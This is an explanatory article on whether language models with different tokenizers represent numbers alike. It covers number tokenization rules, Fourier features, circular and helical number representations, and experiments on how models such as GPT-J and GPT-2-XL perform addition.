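# Do language models with different tokenizers represent numbers in the same way?

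## How language models split numbers, and what comparing them can test

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common English words are usually single tokens, but tokenizers differ more in how they split numbers. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models keeps 347 as one token, while the one for Google's Gemma 2 splits it into three, one per digit.

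Researchers have found that several language models represent numbers in a partly periodic way. Some components of the representation repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so a component with period 10 is similar for 7, 17 and 347, and one with period 2 is similar for all even numbers. There are at least four possible explanations. Models may have learned the same method of addition, placing numbers on a helix (a straight line plus circles of several periods) and turning the circles to add. They may instead add with a large collection of rules of thumb, many of which happen to be periodic. The patterns may come from human text, in which round numbers are more common than their neighbours. Or the tokenizer may shape the representation by determining what a model has to compute at each step.

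Comparing models with different tokenizers can distinguish between these explanations, but only if the tokenizers split the numbers in the test differently.

### What happens to a number inside a model

Llama 3 splits the prompt "347 + 231 =" into four tokens: 347, +, 231 and =. Each token has an index in a fixed list, the vocabulary, but the index doesn't give the number's value. In Llama 3, the number 9 has index 24 and the number 10 has index 605, as Cacioli (2026) reports in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. Anything the model represents about 10 coming after 9 was therefore learned in training.

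The model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, this vector is a list of 4,096 values learned in training. A model has an embedding for 347 only if its tokenizer keeps the number whole. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the model looks up separate embeddings for 3, 4 and 7.

From here on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update as

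$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m_i^l$ is what the MLP part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. At the "=" sign, it can bring in what the stream holds at 347 and at 231. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a model that splits numbers into digits, at the 3 in 347, the network therefore can't yet determine whether the number is three, thirty-something or three hundred and something. The stream can hold the whole number at the 7 at the earliest, and even there another digit might follow.

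The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. In GPT-J the intermediate result has 16,384 entries, each called a neuron. A neuron might, for example, respond strongly whenever the number at the position being processed ends in 7.

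After the last layer (GPT-J has 28), the model converts the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. For the prompt above, Llama 3 has to give 578 the top score in one forward pass, while Gemma 2 needs three passes to produce 5, then 7, then 8.

### Probes and patches

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors, to find out whether some property is readable from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, take the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 and train a probe to output the remainder after division by some $T$. With $T = 10$ the right answer for 347 is 7. They score the probe on numbers that they held back from its training. Because guessing is right half the time for $T = 2$ and a tenth of the time for $T = 10$, they rescale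 accuracy into Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Chance is then 0 and perfection 100% for every $T$. A probe with 55% accuracy at $T = 10$ has a kappa of 50%.

A probe can decode information that the model never uses. It can also miss information that is present but not linearly separable, so Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, treat a failed probe as showing only that the information is hard to decode.

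Comparing remainder probes across tokenizers can also mislead, because the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit. Gemma 2 splits 347 into digits, so the last token is 7, and a probe at that position can get all three remainders right even if the model has computed nothing about the number. Llama 3 has a single token for 347, and its index gives no hint of the last digit, so the same score means that training has put information about the remainders into the embedding. For a model that splits numbers into digits, a remainder that depends on several digits, such as $n$ mod 100 or $n$ mod 7, is a more informative test.

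Activation patching deals with the question of use. Kantamneni and Tegmark run a model on a clean prompt, say "47 + 31 =", and save the residual stream at the token 47. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, "12 + 31 =", and replace the vector at 12 with the saved one. The measure of success is how much the logit of the clean answer, 78, rises:

$$LD = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(78) - \text{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(78)$$

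They average this over 100 pairs of prompts. A large rise means that the vector carried information about 47 and that later layers used it. Researchers can also patch in a simplified version of the vector, such as the nearest point on a fitted helix, to test whether the simplification kept the information the model uses.

In a model that splits digits, 47 occupies two positions. A researcher must choose whether to patch the 4, the 7 or both, and at which layer, because attention may not have combined the digits by a given layer. A helix that is absent at one position and layer could be present at another, so ruling out a helix requires a wider search than in GPT-J.

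### How tokenizers cut numbers

Most tokenizers are built with byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that without a special rule for numbers, BPE may give 710 its own token but not 711, and may split two numbers of the same length in different places. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 2250 into 22 and 50, but 2251 into 225 and 1. Fu and colleagues count single GPT-2 tokens for 819 of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999.

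GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, another open model, have tokenizers of this kind. GPT-J keeps every number from 0 to 361 as a single token when a space comes before it, and Pythia-6.9B does the same for 0 to 557, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark. Each range ends where the first gap in the learned vocabulary happens to fall, not at a limit a designer chose.

Later developers mostly split numbers by a fixed rule. The simplest rule gives every digit its own token, and Baeumel and colleagues list Gemma 2, Qwen 2 (from Alibaba) and Mistral as examples. The other common rule, three-digit chunking, has a token for every number from 0 to 999 and cuts longer numbers into groups. GPT-4 and Llama 3 cut from the left, so 2164 becomes 216 and 4, according to the blog post *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024). The token 216 therefore stands for 2,160 in 2164 but for 216 when it is the whole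 number. Cutting from the right avoids this, because a token's distance from the end of the number fixes its place value. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that works this way, turning 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. For a six-digit number such as 347618, both directions give the same groups.

Recent models still use both rules. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 has one token per digit and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has groups of up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, has tokens for all numbers of one, two and three digits. This is consistent with two other sources. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's, and *Language-Specific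 Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the GPT-4o pattern as groups of one to three digits.

Researchers can check closed models only indirectly. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports an experiment on two of Anthropic's Claude models in September 2026. The experimenters lengthened a number one digit at a time and requested the token count from Anthropic's interface each time. The count rose at the 1st, 4th and 7th digits, and so on up to the 40th. Splitting the number into groups of three from the left would produce this pattern, but the interface only estimates the count and doesn't show where each token begins and ends.

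It is less clear how Llama 4 and Gemma 3 split numbers. Fu and colleagues compute a periodic spectrum over Llama 4's number embeddings, which makes sense only if the model has individual tokens for multi-digit numbers, but this doesn't establish how it splits longer ones. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives Gemma 3's vocabulary size as 262,144 entries and describes a rule that splits text at spaces, but neither fact shows how the model splits digits.

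| Model | Rule for numbers | 347 | 347618 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Learned merges; 0–361 whole after a space | 347 | Irregular pieces | Kantamneni and Tegmark; Singh and Strouse |
| Pythia-6.9B | Learned merges; 0–557 whole | 347 | Irregular pieces | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3, GPT-4 | Groups of three from the left; 0–999 whole | 347 | 347, 618 | *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* |
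| gpt-oss | Groups of up to three; 0–999 whole | 347 | 347, 618 | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | Groups of up to three | 347 | 347, 618 | *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* |
| Two Claude models (September 2026) | Probably groups of three from the left | 347 | 347, 618 | *Watermark Claims Under Test* |
| Arcee Trinity Large | Groups of three from the right | 347 | 347, 618 | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
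| Gemma 2, Qwen 2 | One token per digit | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | One token per digit, after a separate token for the space | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 | Cacioli |
| Qwen3.8 | One token per digit | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 | *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* |

Models in the same family can follow different rules for splitting numbers. Llama 1 and 2 split every number into single digits, but Llama 3 doesn't, according to a history of number tokenization by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. DeepSeek made the same change between DeepSeek-V2, which split digits, and DeepSeek-V3, which has a thousand single-token numbers.

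### What each view predicts when a model splits digits

If models share the helix and the method of addition that goes with it, a model like Gemma 2 should first combine its digits into one representation of the whole number and then process that as GPT-J does. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect Gemma 2 to need extra steps to collate the digits. After those steps, there should be a helix at the last digit or a later position, with the same periods as in the other models (2, 5, 10 and 100), and patching that helix should change the answer. In a weaker version of the view, the model represents each digit on a small circle and adds column by column. That version is much harder to test, because most of the other views also predict a circle of period 10 for a single digit.

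If the rules-of-thumb view is right, a model can add without representing each number as a whole. It would have neurons that respond to simple facts about the digits, such as "the first number ends in 7" or "the last digits add up to more than 9", and each neuron would raise the scores of a few matching output digits. Disabling a group of these neurons should make the model worse at sums that fit their pattern, with little effect on other sums. Periodicity alone would not be evidence against this view, since "ends in 7" is a pattern with period 10.

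The text-statistics view starts from an observation by Fu and colleagues that the frequencies of number tokens in a training corpus already have peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A digit-splitting tokenizer doesn't change the text, but the difference in frequency between 350 and 351 now appears in which digits follow which, instead of in the counts of two tokens. The embedding table has only ten digits in it, so it can't hold a period of 100. This view therefore predicts that the same periods return in later layers, wherever the model represents a number as a whole, and that they appear in sentences about prices or years as much as in sums. They should also depend more on the training text than on how well the model adds.

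If the tokenizer is what matters, its effect should show when the model writes its answer, since a model that writes one digit at a time has to work out only one digit per forward pass. At the "=" sign in "347 + 231 =", a digit-splitting model should represent the 5 clearly, and the 7 and 8 only as far as it needs them to work out whether there is a carry. Fu and colleagues argue that three-digit chunks push a model towards periods that divide 1000, among them 2, 5, 10 and 100, because each output token is a sum modulo 1000 (plus any carry). By the same reasoning, single-digit outputs are sums modulo 10, which would favour periods of 2, 5 and 10 but not 100.

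Finding periods of 2, 5 or 10 in Gemma 2 would therefore do little to decide between the views. They disagree much more about whether such a model builds a representation of the whole number that has a period of 100, and whether it uses that representation to add.

### Why the best-known agreement doesn't test digit splitting

Most people who say that different models represent numbers alike have in mind a finding by Kantamneni and Tegmark. They report helical representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which all use different tokenizers. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums $a + b$ with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

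All three models read every number from 0 to 99 as a single token, and the largest possible answer, 198, is also a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this range because single-token numbers keep the problem simple. The tokenizers differ only on numbers above 361, which never appear in the experiment, so they all split the numbers in a prompt such as "47 + 31 =" the same way.

The agreement is evidence that the helix persists across different vocabularies and separate training runs, and to some extent across architectures, since Llama uses a different type of MLP from GPT-J and Pythia. It doesn't show how a model represents 47 when the tokenizer splits it into 4 and 7. GPT-J and Pythia were also both trained on the Pile, so comparing them can't test whether the helix depends on the training text.

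The wider survey by Fu and colleagues has a similar gap, because none of its eight pretrained models processes numbers digit by digit. They probe the embeddings of models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, and each has single tokens for at least 819 numbers. They also test longer numbers, up to 999,999, which each model also processes in multi-digit pieces.

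Even a simple comparison of models with different tokenizers can help test whether tokenization explains a pattern. Cacioli measured distances between the internal representations of the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models. In all six, one-digit and two-digit numbers were further apart than their sizes alone would predict. The tokenizer could explain this gap in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, where 9 is one token and 10 is two. But the gap also appears in Llama 3, where both numbers are single tokens, so it doesn't require a change in token count.

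Comparisons between released models can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, whichever numbers are tested, because developers change many things at once. Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 in both how it splits numbers and its training data, so a difference in how they represent 347 might not come from the tokenizer. A cleaner design is to train small models that are identical except for the tokenizer, though the results may not carry over to large ones.

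Much of the research on numbers in language models doesn't address this problem. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Eleven mentioned how their models tokenize numbers, and 83 compared models that split numbers into digits with models that keep them whole, without mentioning the difference.

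## Periodic features in number representations

Most of the evidence that language models represent numbers periodically comes from Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence of values into waves of different periods. A researcher can take one dimension of a model's embeddings, list its value for each number from 0 to 999, and measure how much of the variation repeats every 10 numbers. This method works for Llama 3 but not for Gemma 2, which has no embeddings for multi-digit numbers.

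### The Fourier transform of an embedding table

Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, and $N$ the number of embeddings (1,000 for Llama 3). Fu and colleagues define the discrete Fourier transform at frequency $\nu$ as

$$F(\nu) = \frac{e(0) + e(1)\,z + e(2)\,z^2 + \dots + e(N-1)\,z^{N-1}}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad z = \exp(-2\pi i \nu)$$

The frequency $\nu$ is a whole multiple of $1/N$, and the factor $z^n$ is a point on a circle that moves by the same angle each time $n$ goes up by 1. At $\nu = 1/10$ it returns to its start after ten steps, so 7, 17 and 347 all get the same factor. If the embeddings of numbers ending in 7 share something that other embeddings lack, their contributions add up; otherwise the terms mostly cancel. The power at a frequency is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries of $F(\nu)$. A peak at period $T$ means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is well above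 the power at neighbouring frequencies.

At period 2, the factor is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a peak means that even and odd numbers have different embeddings on average. A peak at period 5 means that part of the embedding goes through a full cycle every five numbers, so 2, 7 and 12 are at the same point in the cycle. At period 10, the cycle is twice as long, so 2 and 7 are on opposite sides of it.

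A model that represented only the last digit of each number could have peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, so these peaks are not three independent findings. Anything that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, and the transform splits it into waves with frequencies of 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A peak at 100 would require information about the tens digit too.

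Fu and colleagues find the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3, but they prove that a peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's remainder when divided by that period. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that their Fourier results changed with how many numbers they analysed, and they treat that part of their work as preliminary.

### Circles in networks trained on modular addition

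The idea that a network might add using periodic features comes from much smaller models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token. They trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, which it at first memorised. After about 10,000 passes through this training data, it began to get the other pairs right too.

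From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did this. Its embeddings place each number $a$ on several circles, at the angle $w_k a$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The attention and MLP parts then combine the two numbers with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \alpha = w_k a,\ \ \beta = w_k b$$

and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to turning the point for $a$ by the angle of $b$. For every candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. On one circle, some wrong candidates score almost as well. The network therefore adds up waves of five frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and all five peak together only at the right answer.

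Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. None of the five is related to decimal digits; the period for $k = 14$, for instance, is about 8.07. The network never saw a number written in digits, so nothing in its inputs favoured periods of 2, 5 or 10.

A network can also use the same circles for a different calculation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and named the rotation method Clock. Clock requires multiplying a value from $a$ by a value from $b$, which attention makes possible. When they fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally, the network learned a method they call Pizza, which averages the two points and finds the answer from the line on which the midpoint lies. On a clock face, 2 and 4 have their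 midpoint in the direction of 3, and so do 1 and 5, which also add up to 6. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is always the centre, even when the sums differ.

The two methods give candidate $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

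The extra factor makes the score of the right answer depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, which researchers can check. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Combining several circles compensates for the failures of each one. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

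Many of the networks had no circles. Using a strict criterion, Zhong and colleagues classed 34% of their one-layer transformers as circular, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. Even if that is right, finding a circle in the embeddings doesn't show which steps a network takes to add.

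### How a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL adds

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic features in GPT-2-XL, even though circles are less obviously useful for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around. The model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers wrote questions such as "Put together 15 and 93" with numbers from 0 to 260, so that every answer, up to 520, was a single token. After fine-tuning on 27,400 examples, the model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

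To follow the calculation, they converted the residual stream into an answer at every layer, as if the model had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. This gradual progress towards the answer is hard to reconcile with the model looking up a memorised sum in one step.

Zhou and colleagues then did the same conversion for what each attention or MLP part adds by itself, which gives a score for every possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention part in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same remainders as 108 after division by 5 and 10. Other parts gave higher scores to numbers close to 108, whatever their remainder. They call picking out a remainder "classification" and finding the rough size "approximation".

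A Fourier transform separates these two jobs by splitting the scores into waves with periods of $520/k$. Zhou and colleagues count waves with $k \geq 50$, which have periods of 10.4 or less, as high frequency. Across the test questions, both the attention and the MLP parts of the last 15 layers had high-frequency peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLP parts also had strong low-frequency components.

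The model needs waves with both short and long periods to add accurately. A wave of period 2 separates 108 from 107 but not from 110 or 408, and a wave of period 520 gives 107, 108 and 109 nearly the same score. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the component with period 2, the model was right about whether the answer was even or odd 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the component with period 520, it missed the exact answer more than 96% of the time, but its guesses clustered around the correct number. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves in the final scores were enough to give 108 the highest score.

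To test whether the model depends on these components, they filtered either the low or the high frequencies out of what the attention parts, the MLP parts or both write to the residual stream. Accuracy, 99.74% without a filter, changed as follows:

| Parts filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

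The model's errors fit the explanation. Without low frequencies in the MLP parts, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without high frequencies in the attention parts, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly approximate the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its remainder. The evidence for the role of the MLP layers is stronger. Removing low frequencies from the attention layers lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing them from the MLP layers lowers it by 64. Both kinds of layer contribute more evenly to the remainder, because the model still gets 78% of sums right when high frequencies are removed from the attention layers. Accuracy falls to 27% only when they are removed from the MLP layers as well.

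These filters act on the components that directly affect the scores of the possible answers. They show that GPT-2-XL builds 108 from periodic features, but not how it computes those features from 15 and 93. It may use rotation, as in the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark later argued for a version of this that uses a helix.

The periodic components also appear in multiplication. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on that task, it reached only 74.58% accuracy, but its scores had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, which are all the periods that a last-digit pattern can produce.

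### Other pretrained models, and models without pretraining

The embeddings of GPT-2-XL have peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the same as its answers, and Zhou and colleagues report similar patterns in other pretrained models. They also found these periods without fine-tuning, in the last 15 layers of GPT-J and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, when the prompt included four worked examples.

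Zhou and colleagues could examine only the wrong answers of closed models. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those of Google's PaLM-2. They take this as a hint that these models also use Fourier features. The evidence is weak, because a model that adds column by column and misses a carry will also be off by 10 or 100.

To find out where the features come from, they trained GPT-2-XL on the same addition questions from random initial weights. The model reached 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its scores had the periodic peaks. All its answers were within 2 of the correct one, as expected of a model that approximates the sum without computing the remainder.

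The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, did much worse when trained from scratch, reaching 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, froze them, and trained all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% with each of five random seeds, and training was faster.

Pretraining on text therefore produced number embeddings that made addition much easier to learn, while training on 27,400 sums did not. Zhou and colleagues credit the Fourier features, but pretrained embeddings also contain other information, such as how large a number is, and the experiment transfers all of it. Removing the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 before the transfer would test more directly whether the Fourier features are responsible.

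### Building the features in

If pretrained embeddings help because they are periodic, a designer could supply periodic embeddings from the start. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, do this with a formula in place of learned number embeddings. For a number $x$ and a period $T$, they use the point

$$\phi(x, T) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T}\right)$$

For whole numbers of up to three digits, the embedding consists of $\phi(x,10)$, $\phi(x,100)$ and $\phi(x,1000)$, which gives two entries per digit. The number 347 is 7/10 of the way round the first circle, 47/100 round the second and 347/1000 round the third. On the third circle, 347 and 348 are only about a third of a degree apart, so the circles with shorter periods are needed to distinguish them. Decimals have additional circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on.

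Every number takes up one position in the text, however long it is. To read each digit of the answer, the program compares two entries of the final vector with ten points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the best match. The model can therefore produce all the digits in one forward pass.

Zhou and colleagues trained models with the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B from random weights on arithmetic alone, and compared FoNE with two ordinary ways of splitting numbers:

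| Task | FoNE | One token per digit | Llama 3 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% |
| Multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% |

FoNE also needed less data to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition: 6,400 examples, compared with 409,600 for the ordinary methods. In the ICLR version, Zhou and colleagues add that a FoNE model with 38 million parameters did better than a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B.

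These results show that a transformer can calculate accurately with ready-made Fourier features, but they are much weaker evidence about models that learn such features from text. FoNE changes the embedding, the number of tokens and the way the model gives its answer, so the gains could come from any of these. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced the circles with a plain list of digits, so that 567 became 5, 6, 7. The best accuracy was still 99.3%, though this took 100 passes through the data and FoNE did better after 6. The circles seem to make learning faster and more exact, but a model can add quite well without them.

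The formula also makes addition simpler. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) points out that numbers encoded this way can be added with a simple operation on each component separately. A model that has to develop its own embeddings during training does not start with this structure.

A model with a period of 10 doesn't need the periods of 2 and 5 found in pretrained models to add. FoNE got 100% on decimal addition with base period 10 alone, and adding base periods 2 and 5 made no difference. With base period 5 alone, accuracy fell to 1.52%, because digits such as 2 and 7 share a point on the circle. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shorter periods make the representation more robust. A simpler possibility is that they are by-products of representing the last digit, since most last-digit patterns contain waves with several of these periods.

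Fourier features can also help a model that reads one digit at a time. Zhou and colleagues embedded each digit as a point on a circle of period 10 and combined this with Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's position within its number. They trained the model on sums of up to 10 digits and tested it on sums of up to 50, where it was consistently more accurate than with Abacus embeddings alone. A model that splits numbers into digits could therefore benefit from representing each digit on a circle without representing the whole number on one.

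## The view that models share a helix and an addition algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark have made the most detailed case that different language models add in the same way. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B place every number on a helix, and that the models add two numbers, such as 37 and 45, by rotating one number's helix by the angles of the other's. The evidence that the models store numbers on a helix is stronger than the evidence that they add by rotation, and a model could do the first without the second.

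Most of the experiments are on GPT-J, because its simple MLPs make individual neurons easier to interpret.

### Fitting the helix

To see how GPT-J represents numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on every integer from 0 to 360 and took the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. From 0 to 99, a number's position along the first of these directions changes almost linearly with its value. This pattern breaks sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region.

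A helix combines the two patterns. On a spiral staircase with ten steps per turn, steps 7, 17 and 27 are directly above one another, but each is higher than the last. The "generalized helix" has several circles of this kind, all sharing one upward direction:

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

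$B(a)$ is a list of nine values that depend only on the number. $C$ is a matrix with nine columns, and each column gives the direction in the residual stream along which the model represents one of those values. Everything specific to a model is in $C$. (The sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the nine values do any work.)

To find $C$ for a given layer, they took the vectors at the first number in the prompts "$a + b$ =", with $a$ from 0 to 99. They used PCA to reduce each vector from 4,096 entries to 100, then used linear regression to find the 100-by-9 matrix that best predicts the reduced vectors from $B(a)$. Reversing the PCA step turns this into a matrix for the full residual stream. They repeated the fit with every combination of one to four periods to check how many circles a good fit requires.

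Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. The peaks in their Fourier results suggested 2, 5 and 10. They were wary of long periods in those results, but included 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Even the peak at 2 was fragile. It appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361, possibly because the transform of an odd count of numbers has no frequency of exactly one half. All four periods appeared again when they later examined individual neurons, which makes the choice look less arbitrary.

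In the fitted helix, the circles with longer periods are mostly larger. The directions in $C$ are nearly at right angles, so a model can change a number's position on one circle with little effect on the others. The exception is the sine of period 100, which overlaps with the linear term. Between 0 and 99, it is positive for the smaller numbers and negative for the larger ones, so it also carries some information about size.

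### Testing whether GPT-J uses it

A helix could fit the vectors well without affecting the model's answers. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the point for $a$ on the fitted helix instead of the saved vector for $a$. If the helix leaves out information the model uses, the logit of the correct answer should rise less than with the saved vector. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

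They compared the helix with four alternatives. The full vector shows how much there is to recover. The PCA baseline keeps the vector's nine most important components. The circular fit drops the linear term from the helix, and the polynomial fit replaces the waves with $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise in the logit at any layer:

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Full vector |
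|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a$ mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the full effect on the answer, compared with 73% for PCA, even though the helix explains less of the variation in the vectors. This is a demanding comparison because PCA picks the nine directions that capture the most variation, while the helix uses nine functions fixed in advance. The polynomial, which captures the size of a number but not its last digit, recovers only 37%.

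The circles without the line do almost as well as the helix, at 82%. Addition in GPT-J therefore seems to depend mainly on the periodic part, though 100 pairs of prompts are too few to read much into a gap of 0.38.

On three tasks (division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for $x$), the helix does worse than PCA. On division, it does no better than the polynomial, possibly because rounding down removes most of what the last digit contributes. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix's weaker results as a sign that GPT-J's number representations may contain more than a helix, and that the model may use the extra structure for some tasks. The result for solving for $x$ is the hardest to explain if numbers are represented only as a helix, because the model only has to repeat $a$ and the helix should be enough for that.

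Several controls support the result for addition:

- They fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than PCA, so the fit doesn't depend on having seen each number.
- They assigned the numbers to the vectors in random order and fitted a helix to that. Patching it in had no useful effect, so nine waves and lines can't imitate just any arrangement of 100 vectors.
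- They removed the helix directions from the residual stream and left the rest. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector at that position.
- They repeated the patching on the second number in the prompt, with similar results.

Another test shows that the helix is a continuous curve, not just 100 separate points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 and a line to the numbers that don't end in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each landed roughly in its expected position. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

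The helix fit is much less effective on GPT-J's raw embeddings than one layer later, so the first layer helps put numbers into the form that addition uses. Studies that look only at embedding tables may therefore miss part of the structure.

### Adding 37 and 45 on the circles

In the Clock algorithm, a model adds the two numbers' angles on every circle. A number $a$ is at the angle $360° \times a/T$ on the circle of period $T$. For 37 + 45, the angles are:

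| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 45 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | The answer is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Its remainder after division by 5 is 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | Its last two digits are 82 |

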